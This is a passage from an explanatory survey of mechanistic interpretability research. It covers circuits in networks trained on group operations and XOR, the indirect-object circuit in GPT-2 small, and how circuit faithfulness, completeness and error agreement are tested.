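This generalisation helps to explain why earlier researchers found no simple pattern in networks that had learned to multiply modulo 113. They used a standard Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, and it showed every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of transform. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime also form a group under multiplication, and each is a power of one suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. To multiply 4 (which is 3⁴) by 5 (which is 3⁵), one adds the exponents to get 9. The powers repeat after six steps, so 3⁹ is the same as 3³, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 6. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* analysed the network in terms of these exponents,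 only a few frequencies remained. The network had reduced multiplication to addition, using a readable circuit that researchers would have missed with the standard transform alone.

Chughtai and colleagues reported evidence like that for the clock. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and ablating the rest of the logits left the loss unchanged. Across different groups and random starting weights, networks consistently appeared to use the same general algorithm but with different representations. The researchers took this as support for weak universality, in which networks share principles but not particular circuits.

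Stander and others then studied the same task and architecture but described a different algorithm, based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place form one coset. This explanation involves membership of cosets rather than matrices, and experiments supported both explanations.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. The network's matrices act on a small, finite set of vectors and merely permute them. For rearrangements of five objects, there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. This also accounts for the cosets, because all the rearrangements that move a given vector to the same place form a coset. Wu and colleagues wrote the circuit for one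 representation as

f(c | a, b) = − Σ (u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v) × ReLU(p · (u − v))

where u and v run over all pairs of vectors in the set, p is a fixed direction, and the dot multiplies two vectors to measure their overlap. Each pair of vectors has its own neuron (or several that together act as one). For the right answer, ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹) leaves every vector in place, so the overlap is greatest when u and v are the same vector. But in that case u − v = 0, the ReLU is zero, and the large overlap costs nothing. For a wrong answer, large overlaps coincide with pairs that have a positive ReLU value, and the minus sign turns them into a penalty.

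### Scoring an explanation with a proof

Earlier researchers also had evidence for their accounts, so Wu and colleagues needed a way to show that their own was better. They used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which turns an explanation into a proven lower bound on the network's accuracy. A program takes the network's weights and the explanation and computes the bound. The bound must hold even if the explanation is false, so the program can use the explanation to guide the calculation but cannot assume it is true.

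Two trivial programs give a lower bound on a network's accuracy. One always returns 0%, which is correct for any network and takes almost no computation. The other runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, which takes a lot of computation but no understanding of the network. A good explanation should make it possible to get a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation than running every input.

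For the group networks, the program uses the explanation to build an idealised network. It calculates the right answer's lead in that network, and then an upper bound on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer leads by 3.0 and that no logit can differ by more than 1.0. In the worst case, the right answer's logit drops by 1.0 and a rival's rises by 1.0. That leaves a lead of 1.0, so the program can count the input as correct. If the bound were 2.0, a rival could overtake the right answer, so the program could not count the input, even if the real network answers it correctly.

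The explanation saves work because the idealised score depends only on the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹. Because of this symmetry, the lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and the program can calculate it once instead of repeating the calculation for each pair.

For rearrangements of five objects, the method ran three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Wu and colleagues could not obtain any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This is good evidence that those explanations left out something that matters numerically, but weaker evidence that they were wrong. Wu's group designed the proofs for all the competing explanations, and a better proof from the same explanation might have given a stronger guarantee. A low guarantee can mean that the explanation is poor or that the calculation was too cautious,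 so the results for the other 55% of networks are also hard to interpret.

Yip and others, cited by Wu and colleagues, took a related approach to modular addition. They found that the ReLU neurons can be understood as jointly performing numerical integration, and they used this to bound the network's error. This fills a gap in the original account of the clock, in which Nanda and colleagues approximated the neurons by products of sines and cosines but did not derive how ReLUs produce these products.

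Such proofs seem unlikely to extend to larger networks. *Compact Proofs* found that shorter proofs require and provide more understanding, but that unexplained remainders add up. If a hundred parts of a network each have an unexplained remainder that could shift a logit by 0.05, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 5, although in practice most of the shifts would probably cancel. The earlier tests avoid this problem by measuring averages over inputs, but they guarantee nothing about any particular input.

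### Many circuits for one small network

In each of these disputes, researchers eventually found evidence that favoured one account or reconciled the two, but such evidence may not always exist. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, only one value of it can fit the data. Méloux and others (2025) examined whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense, using MLPs that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough that every candidate explanation could be listed. They searched from circuits to algorithms that could describe them, and from algorithms to places in the network that could be carrying them out. In both directions, many incompatible explanations passed the usual tests.

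A network can compute the function XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". One can also interpret the same activation in different ways. A neuron whose activation is high only when both inputs are 0 could stand for "neither", or, if one reads a low value as "true", for "at least one". Both readings fit every activation equally well if one adjusts the rest of the algorithm to match.

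In 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong, under the name unruly abstractions, examined this problem in a series of posts, "Which Circuit is it?". The main test case was a network trained on XOR, with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Its ten connections can be kept or dropped in 1,024 ways. Several of the resulting subcircuits gave the right answer on all four inputs, although they kept different neurons and none contained the others. Choosing the smallest did not identify a single subcircuit, because some had the same number of connections in different places.

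The posts then applied increasingly demanding tests, mainly to two subcircuits numbered 34 and 44. Adding noise to the inputs made every subcircuit sometimes disagree with the full network. Neither noise nor inputs far outside the usual range, such as 10 in place of 1, clearly favoured 34 or 44. When the author trained a second XOR network with almost no noise in its data, a different pair of subcircuits performed best. One did better with noise and the other with unusual inputs.

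Changing activations inside the network gave slightly more information. When the author set neurons shared by the subcircuit and the full network to ordinary values, subcircuit 34 matched the full network a little more closely than subcircuit 44 did. Extreme values in those neurons gave almost no information, because the neurons' outputs level off at the extremes and nearly all subcircuits passed. Ordinary values in neurons outside the subcircuits had little effect on the answer. But extreme values there made every subcircuit fail, because the full network's output changed when it should have stayed the same under every explanation.

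The last result shows that a circuit's boundary holds only within some range of conditions. If the extreme values never occur in normal use, the failure is no more informative than a wrong answer after zero ablation. It matters more to someone who wants to edit the network or guarantee its behaviour under attack.

The fourth post, *comparing across possible worlds*, used activation patching, treating each whole subcircuit as one component. Several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency (restoring the subcircuit's activations restores the answer) and necessity (corrupting them destroys it). Two further tests concerned the rest of the network. Completeness required that the rest could not restore the answer without the subcircuit, and independence required that the answer survive when the rest was corrupted. Subcircuit 34 alone had the highest score on both. However, several versions of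 it, with the same neurons but different connections, all scored the same.

### Choosing between explanations

One response to these results is to require stricter tests. The XOR experiments and the proofs for group networks offer some support for this. In the XOR experiments, the two tests of the rest of the network separated candidates that the sufficiency and necessity tests had not. But versions of subcircuit 34 remained tied after every test in the series so far, and the author's next step is to study the weights instead of the activations. The XOR experiments cover one tiny network with a few rival circuits, so they show that the usual tests can fail to single out an explanation, but not how often this happens in larger models. Language models can have the same problem, since pruning from different random seeds can return different circuits.

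Another response is to accept several explanations when they describe the same computation at different levels. The approximate remainder method covers both clock and pizza, and the vectors found by Wu and colleagues connect matrices with cosets. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) similarly question the habit of treating structural differences between circuits as evidence of different mechanisms. Accepting several explanations works when somebody can show how the descriptions fit together, but it doesn't help with two circuits that merely produce the same outputs. A sufficiently abstract description, such as "the network adds modulo 59", would also fit almost any network that solves the task.

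A more practical response is to judge an explanation by its predictions and not insist that it be unique. On this view, two circuits that give the same predictions for every input and edit a researcher cares about are equally good, and the researcher can use whichever is more convenient. For the constant-attention network, the pizza explanation meets this standard better than the clock does, because it correctly predicted which sums would fail when only one circle was left. But the standard depends on the range of predictions tested. The leading subcircuits of the XOR network trained with almost no noise give the same outputs on all four ordinary inputs but behave very differently elsewhere, so a researcher who tested only those four would have missed the difference.

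## How GPT-2 small picks the indirect object

Researchers cannot run every possible input through a language model, as they could with the arithmetic networks, so they usually study one narrow task. The best-known circuit from this top-down approach comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave", so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

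Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling them with common first names, places and objects. Over 100,000 prompts, the mean logit difference between the right name and the repeated one was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one on 99.3% of the prompts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used their own version of the task in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. In their test the model could output any token in its vocabulary, and it produced the right name 92% of the time.

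The task appealed to Wang and colleagues partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They claimed that GPT-2 small implements this algorithm with 26 of its 144 attention heads.

### Seven classes of heads

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 heads into seven classes. The table shows what each class does in the example sentence, where the model predicts the next word at the final "to". Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

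| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | the token before "went" was "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | this name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | the same information, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid the first "John" |
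| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | a higher logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | a lower logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | one or both names | mostly a higher logit for "Mary", if the name movers are missing |

The model detects the repeated name in two ways. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. Previous-token and induction heads pair up as in the "Dursley" example, so at the second "John" the induction heads attend to "went", the word after the first "John". In the original induction circuit, this would raise the logit for "went". Here, later heads use the induction heads' output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the later heads do this.

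The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) suppress the repeated name by changing where the name movers attend. An attention head computes a query vector at its own position and a key vector at each earlier position. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query and copies a third vector, the value, from them. The S-inhibition heads collect information about the repetition from the second "John" and write it at "to", where it alters the name movers' queries. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

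The negative name movers work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model hedge, since training heavily penalises confident mistakes. The backup name movers contribute little on ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues found them only when ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by just 5%, an example of self-repair. Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to "John". The researchers acknowledged that their choice of eight was arbitrary.

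### Working back from the output

Wang and colleagues found these heads by tracing information backwards from the logits with a technique they called path patching. For each prompt, they prepared a reference prompt from the same template with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave an apple to". The reference prompt also calls for a name, but no name is repeated, so there is no single right answer.

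Path patching measures how much one component, the sender, matters to another, the receiver. The researchers first ran the original and reference prompts and stored all the activations. They then ran the original prompt again with the sender set to its value from the reference prompt and all other heads frozen at their original values, so the change could reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs. They recorded the receiver's input from this run. In a final run on the original prompt, they gave the receiver this recorded input and let the later layers respond normally. A large drop in the logit difference, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts, meant the connection mattered.

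With the logits as the receiver, only a few heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. To examine what the first three heads, the name movers, do, Wang and colleagues put a name's vector through the weights that determine what each head copies and converted the result into logits. The same name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with below 20% for an average head. This is evidence that the name movers copy names in general.

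The researchers next took the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. They traced the values of those heads back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and the induction heads' keys at "went" back to the previous-token heads. They also ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens. Most of the heads from the first three classes in the table showed the expected attention patterns there too, so their labels do not depend only on sentences about Mary and John.

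Path patching can show that a connection matters, but not what information it carries. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), which generalised the method, describes it as a formalism for claims about localisation. The evidence for the algorithm therefore depends on additional tests of what each head attends to and writes.

### A name and a position

The most informative of these tests concerned the S-inhibition heads. These heads could reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John" or to the position where "John" first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by copying the heads' outputs from altered prompts into the original run.

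Swapping the first two names gives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to". "John" is still the repeated name, but its first occurrence is now where "Mary" was. Outputs from this prompt carry the right name but the wrong position. They lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" now had the higher logit. Outputs from a prompt with new names in the original order carry the right position but an unrelated name. They lowered the difference only to 2.45. When both signals were wrong, it fell to −3.16.

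The two effects roughly add up:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 if it points to the right name and −1 if it points to the other name. The name signal counts as 0 if the name is unrelated. For the swapped prompt, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. The formula's average error was 7% of the original logit difference.

The model therefore relies more on the repeated name's position than on the name itself, a detail the three-step algorithm does not specify. The position signal probably encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John", because adding text at the start of the prompt, which shifts both by the same amount, barely changed the logit difference. Wang and colleagues considered a full account of this signal one of the most interesting open questions.

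### How the circuit did on its own tests

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over prompts that used the same template but three different names. This average removes the information that one name is repeated, which an average over ordinary prompts would have kept because they all repeat a name. It still keeps the information that a name should come next, so the circuit explains how the model chooses between the names but not why it predicts a name at all.

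The 26-head circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the effect. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the less clear-cut heads. It came within 0.1 of the full model, so it was better than the larger circuit if judged by faithfulness alone.

The larger circuit did better on completeness. When Wang and colleagues removed random groups of heads, or a whole class at a time, from both the circuit and the full model, the gap between their logit differences was small for the 26-head circuit and much larger for the 13-head one. They then built groups head by head to make the gap as large as possible. With these groups, the gap for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. The groups mixed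 several classes of head. One, for example, consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The researchers could not say what the circuit was missing.

To test minimality, Wang and colleagues removed each head after first removing a chosen group of others. For example, removing 8.10 after the other three S-inhibition heads lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but to pass, a head only had to change the logit difference by 1% of its original value, in either direction. Removing name mover 9.6 after the other two name movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, so 9.6 counts as necessary even though this result doesn't show that it helps to produce the answer.

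If the model finds the right answer by detecting repetition, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should confuse it. The researchers tested this prediction by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part in which John gives something away. The model preferred "John" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports the role of repetition, but Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of such prompts without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the researchers' account did not cover.

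The largest gap that Wang and colleagues admitted in their explanation is the role of the MLPs, all of which they left running in every test of the circuit. Ablating the first MLP alone made the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, as did ablating all the later MLPs together. The 26 heads therefore need the MLPs to produce the answer, but the explanation does not cover what the MLPs do. Wang and colleagues also did not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They looked briefly at the larger GPT-2 medium and again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output, but some of these did not attend to either name.

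### An answer key for automated searches

In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Neel Nanda called this perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. It soon became a standard test for automated methods, mainly because Wang and colleagues had published a list of heads that others could check their results against. The task is also convenient because the answer is a single token, researchers can vary the names and wording systematically, and even small models do well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists the existing literature as another reason for choosing it.

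In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) used Wang and colleagues' circuit to test ACDC, the search that removes one edge at a time. They first had to turn the list of heads into a list of edges. Wang and colleagues had described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the next, along with the MLPs. This gave 1,041 edges out of nearly 33,000. On their prompts, the circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model.

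ACDC worked back from the output and used three-name prompts as the reference, as Wang and colleagues had done. In the run that Conmy and colleagues present as their main example, it took eight minutes and returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed. These nine were enough to perform the task, but they included no negative name movers, and Conmy and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether they included previous-token heads. With a lower threshold for keeping edges, ACDC found both classes, but also many heads that were not among the 26.

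The choice of measure partly explains the missing heads. A search for components that keep the logit difference high will discard the negative name movers, because removing them raises it. The main ACDC example instead measured how close all the output probabilities stayed to the model's, but ACDC still found the negative heads only at very low thresholds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, claims that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for this task, which overstates what Conmy and colleagues found.

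Over a range of thresholds, ACDC separated published edges from other edges with a score of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With zero ablation, the score fell to 0.54. These scores treat the published circuit as correct, but Conmy and colleagues warned that the published circuits probably include unnecessary edges and omit important ones. A head that is missing from the published list counts as an error if a search finds it, even though the completeness test had already suggested that the list was incomplete.

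### What a match confirms

An automated search that followed a fixed procedure and did not use the labels found some of the same heads as the published circuit. This overlap is evidence that the researchers did not choose their heads arbitrarily. It is also reasonable evidence that the procedure works, at least on tasks of this kind.

Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, goes further. His system learns by trial and error to remove edges, and he argues that recovering the published heads shows that a circuit "captures the real mechanism", because people found those heads independently of the system's reward. But those people also used patching, with prompts of the same form, and Mueller and colleagues note that the choice of comparison prompt largely defines the task. Two methods that share these choices can miss the same things. For instance, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit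 Evaluation*, found that both the published circuit and automatically found ones miss most of the model's errors.

Khadka adds two checks: ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour, and a random set of edges of the same size should fail to reproduce it. Passing both makes a chance match unlikely, but a different circuit could also pass them.

Finding the same heads also doesn't show what they do. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the work of explaining them too. They gave an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 the heads of several published circuits and had it run experiments to work out their roles. Its explanations often agreed with the published ones. But when the researchers asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit, it listed most of the heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5, which judged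 the agent's answers, also showed signs of knowing the circuit. The agent's accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with scrambled data, so it did rely on its experiments to some extent. Even so, this circuit is too well known to be a good test of whether an AI system can make discoveries.

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that needs no ground truth. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They measured the effect of swapping every pair of heads and checked whether heads in the same published class were more interchangeable than heads in different classes. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published classes scored 0.21 and random groupings averaged −0.28. This supports the grouping more directly than another successful search would, although the score is modest and does not show whether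 the labels are right.

To avoid relying on an uncertain reference circuit, Mueller and colleagues trained a separate model to perform the task with a circuit they had specified in advance. They could then score each search method against edges known to be correct. However, a method that succeeds on this model may still fail on GPT-2 small, which learned its mechanism from ordinary text, and nobody has a complete list of that mechanism's parts.

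## What the indirect-object circuit leaves out

The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues listed recover 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, but the circuit failed their hardest test of completeness. Other researchers have since tested it in several new ways and found that a circuit's score depends heavily on the testing procedure, and that this circuit misses most of the model's mistakes.

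### Why removing a name mover changes so little

The name movers copy the right name to the output, yet ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this self-repair in ordinary text. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate how much a head's own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They call this the head's direct effect. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by exactly this amount. Self-repair is the discrepancy:

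self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ablated one head at a time in several families of models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the prediction improved without the head.

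Some of the repair is a side effect of layer normalisation. Before the model computes the logits, this step divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. A head that supports the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream, and the model then divides everything else by a smaller number. If S is the factor before ablation and S′ the factor afterwards, then

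change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21 instead of −0.5, so the loss shrinks by more than half even though no later head or neuron has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this mechanism makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but considered the figure rough.

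Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this effect, but different prompts involved different neurons. Attention heads can do the same. McDougall and others, cited by Rushing and Nanda, found heads that suppress copied tokens and do so less when an earlier head is ablated, which partly explains the self-repair in the indirect-object task.

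The backup name movers may not be a separate kind of head. Rushing and Nanda point out that these heads sometimes copy names on more general text without any ablation. The heads also began to copy names on the indirect-object prompts when they received the residual stream from the name movers' earlier position. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the stream carries a signal that a name is needed, and that the first heads to act on it also cancel it. They noticed no such repair for previous-token and induction heads.

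Self-repair makes it hard to say how important a component is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to show this. The model's output is y = x + f, where x normally equals an input u. In one version, f is always −x, so y is always 0. In the other, f is 0 when x equals u and u otherwise. If u = 3, ablating x by setting it to 0 leaves y unchanged in both versions, at 0 in the first and 3 in the second. Ablation therefore gives x an importance of zero in both, although x normally supplies the whole output in the second.

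Rushing and Nanda thought this problem was less serious for circuits than for importance scores. A circuit search only has to decide which components to include, and partial repair will seldom hide the few that matter far more than the rest. That is reasonable for ordinary text, but on a narrow task the repair can be almost complete, as it was for the name movers. Wang and colleagues still found those heads because path patching to the logits holds the later heads fixed, which stops them from compensating. Rushing and Nanda also warned that ablation can push a model into states that no input would produce. To limit this, they suggested using path patching instead of replacing whole components, and avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream most.

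### One circuit, many scores

The 87% for the published circuit came from one of several reasonable procedures. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures in seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Researchers can ablate whole heads or single edges, replace the ablated activations with averages or with values from another prompt, and do this at every token or only at those where the circuit does not specify a head.

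Miller and colleagues varied how the published circuit was tested. Wang and colleagues had described edges between heads but tested the circuit by ablating whole heads. Ablating every edge outside the circuit instead gave substantially higher scores. The median score was well over 100% when both edges and token positions were specified, which is closest to the original hypothesis. Ablating heads at every token position lowered the scores, as did resample ablation, though the effect of resampling was statistically clear only for whole heads. Using more three-name prompts to compute the average raised the score.

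The circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Both have a mean of 3, so dividing the circuit's mean by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 100%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 80% and 200%, which average 140%. On the real prompts, the second method also gave substantially higher scores. Individual scores varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the model's logit difference was close to zero.

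In a 2026 retest by Zhang and colleagues, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 with mean ablation and 0.644 with resample ablation. The first figure may be higher than the original 87% partly because they averaged 128 prompts per template instead of about seven. For resampling, they took each activation from a single three-name prompt, which could also have a different object and place. The ablation method can also change which of two circuits scores closer to 1. A circuit found by edge pruning scored 1.486 with mean ablation, much further from 1 than the published circuit, but 1.002 with resampling. The resampling comparison somewhat favours edge pruning, because Zhang and colleagues used resampling scores to choose the size of its circuit.

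Miller and colleagues argue that these scores differ partly because the ablation helps to define the task. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, while replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts keeps it. The same problem arises in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only the position of each character. That edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resampling, because the positions are the same in every input. ACDC and two other search methods had appeared to make errors on this model and a similar one. When Miller and colleagues used resampling both to search for the circuits and to define the correct ones, and scored edges throughout, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

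This is a good defence against the charge that a circuit must be wrong if its score changes with the ablation, but it does not cover every variation. The number of prompts in an average and the order of a division can also change the score, and neither changes the task. A researcher who reports only one percentage hides these choices.

The circuit's size also depends on the target faithfulness score. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) studies a fine-tuned model with the same number of heads and MLPs as GPT-2 small. Raising faithfulness beyond 85–90% in that model required a much larger circuit. The paper treats anything below 85% as too inaccurate to count as a circuit.

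### Statistical tests and single sentences

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with three strict statistical tests. The equivalence test requires that, on a random prompt, the circuit is as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. The independence test ablates the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's scores are still related to the full model's scores. If they are, something relevant to the task lies outside the circuit. The minimality test removes each edge and compares the resulting change with the change from removing an edge of a random path added to the circuit.

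The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests. Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three, so a circuit can pass them. Among circuits found in trained models, an induction circuit passed the tests for independence and minimality, a circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality, and one for predicting a later year ("The war lasted from 1732 to 17…") passed none.

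These failures mean different things for the circuit. The equivalence test ignores how much the circuit and the model differ. A circuit whose logit difference was always 0.01 below the model's would fail, while one whose logit difference was 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it can reject edges from backup heads that matter only when other heads are missing. Wang and colleagues had tested for such cases by removing other heads first. The independence failure is harder to dismiss because it agrees with Wang and colleagues' own finding that the circuit is incomplete. Shi and colleagues describe their tests as stringent, and also found that the published circuits were far from random subnetworks.

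Averages can also hide large failures on particular sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which the circuit and the model differed most. They measured the difference by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ. In a million pairs of original and replacement prompts with the same object and place, the mean was 0.59 and the maximum was 8.83. If the model were certain of one name, the circuit would give that name a probability of about 55% at a divergence of 0.59 and about 0.015% at 8.83.

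The circuit performed worst on quite ordinary sentences. In one, Alicia and Steven have fun at the hospital, and the prompt ends with "Steven gave a kiss to". The model's top answer was "Alicia", but the circuit's was "Steven", by a wide margin. The circuit repeated the subject in all ten of the worst cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list for these matched prompts. Large failures were more common with certain objects, especially "kiss" and "necklace". The researchers suggested that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit, but basketballs also appear among the worst cases, and the dataset has only eight objects.

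They also ran a harsher version in which the replacement prompt could have a different object and place, and the mean divergence rose to 5.15. One could object that this version brings in irrelevant information, but they replied that changing the object or place should not matter, because no head in the published explanation has a role that depends on either.

Large failures were rare. In the matched version, 99% of pairs had a divergence below 2.49. Not every circuit has such failures. The divergence for the circuit that predicts years never exceeded 0.60, yet that circuit failed all three of the strict statistical tests. A circuit can therefore stay close to the model on every tested input and still fail a test for exact equivalence.

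### Right answers and wrong answers

GPT-2 small sometimes gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A circuit that describes how the model works should do the same on the same prompts, but the usual scores hardly test this because such mistakes are rare. In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues therefore scored the circuit separately on the prompts the model gets right and those it gets wrong.

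correct agreement = share of the model's right choices that the circuit also makes

error agreement = share of the model's wrong choices that the circuit also makes

The model chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would therefore match the model on 99.1% of prompts but on none of its mistakes. The published circuit comes close to this. With mean ablation, it matched 99.5% of the model's right choices but only 15.2% of its wrong ones, giving the right name on the other 84.8%. It therefore chose the right name more often than the model it is meant to explain.

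Circuits from automated searches had the same problem. The table gives each circuit's faithfulness F and its two agreement figures, with mean ablation first and resample ablation second.

| Circuit | Size | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 26 heads | 0.956 / 0.644 | 99.5% / 91.2% | 15.2% / 40.6% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 / 0.887 | 97.3% / 91.5% | 11.8% / 24.8% |
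| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 / 0.905 | 99.1% / 97.8% | 41.7% / 51.4% |
| Edge pruning | 256–268 edges | 1.486 / 1.002 | 98.3% / 93.7% | 11.4% / 17.6% |

The searches selected circuits to match all of the model's output probabilities, whether or not the model was right. EAP-IG's circuit reproduced the most errors, but it contains about a fifth of all the edges in GPT-2 small. Edge pruning's circuit had an almost perfect F of 1.002 with resampling but failed to reproduce more than four-fifths of the errors.

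One explanation is that the search data contained too few mistakes, only 135 in 13,000 prompts. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the total weight in an ACDC search, agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on mistakes but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. A lack of examples is therefore at most part of the explanation. They also studied Gemma-2 2B, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice science questions. It got 38.4% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of its edges reproduced 80.3% of its right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

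A more serious objection is that the model's mistakes tend to have small margins. If the model prefers the wrong name by 0.2 logits, a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice, but it would not reverse a correct choice with a margin of 4 logits. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each mistake with a correct choice whose margin was within 0.1 logits of the mistake's. They found partners for 805 of the 884 mistakes. With mean ablation, the published circuit matched the model on 94.9% of the paired correct choices and 14.8% of the mistakes. For the EAP-IG circuit, the gap between these two rates shrank from 57 to 40 percentage points. Small margins therefore explain little of the gap for the published circuit but a fair part of it for EAP-IG.

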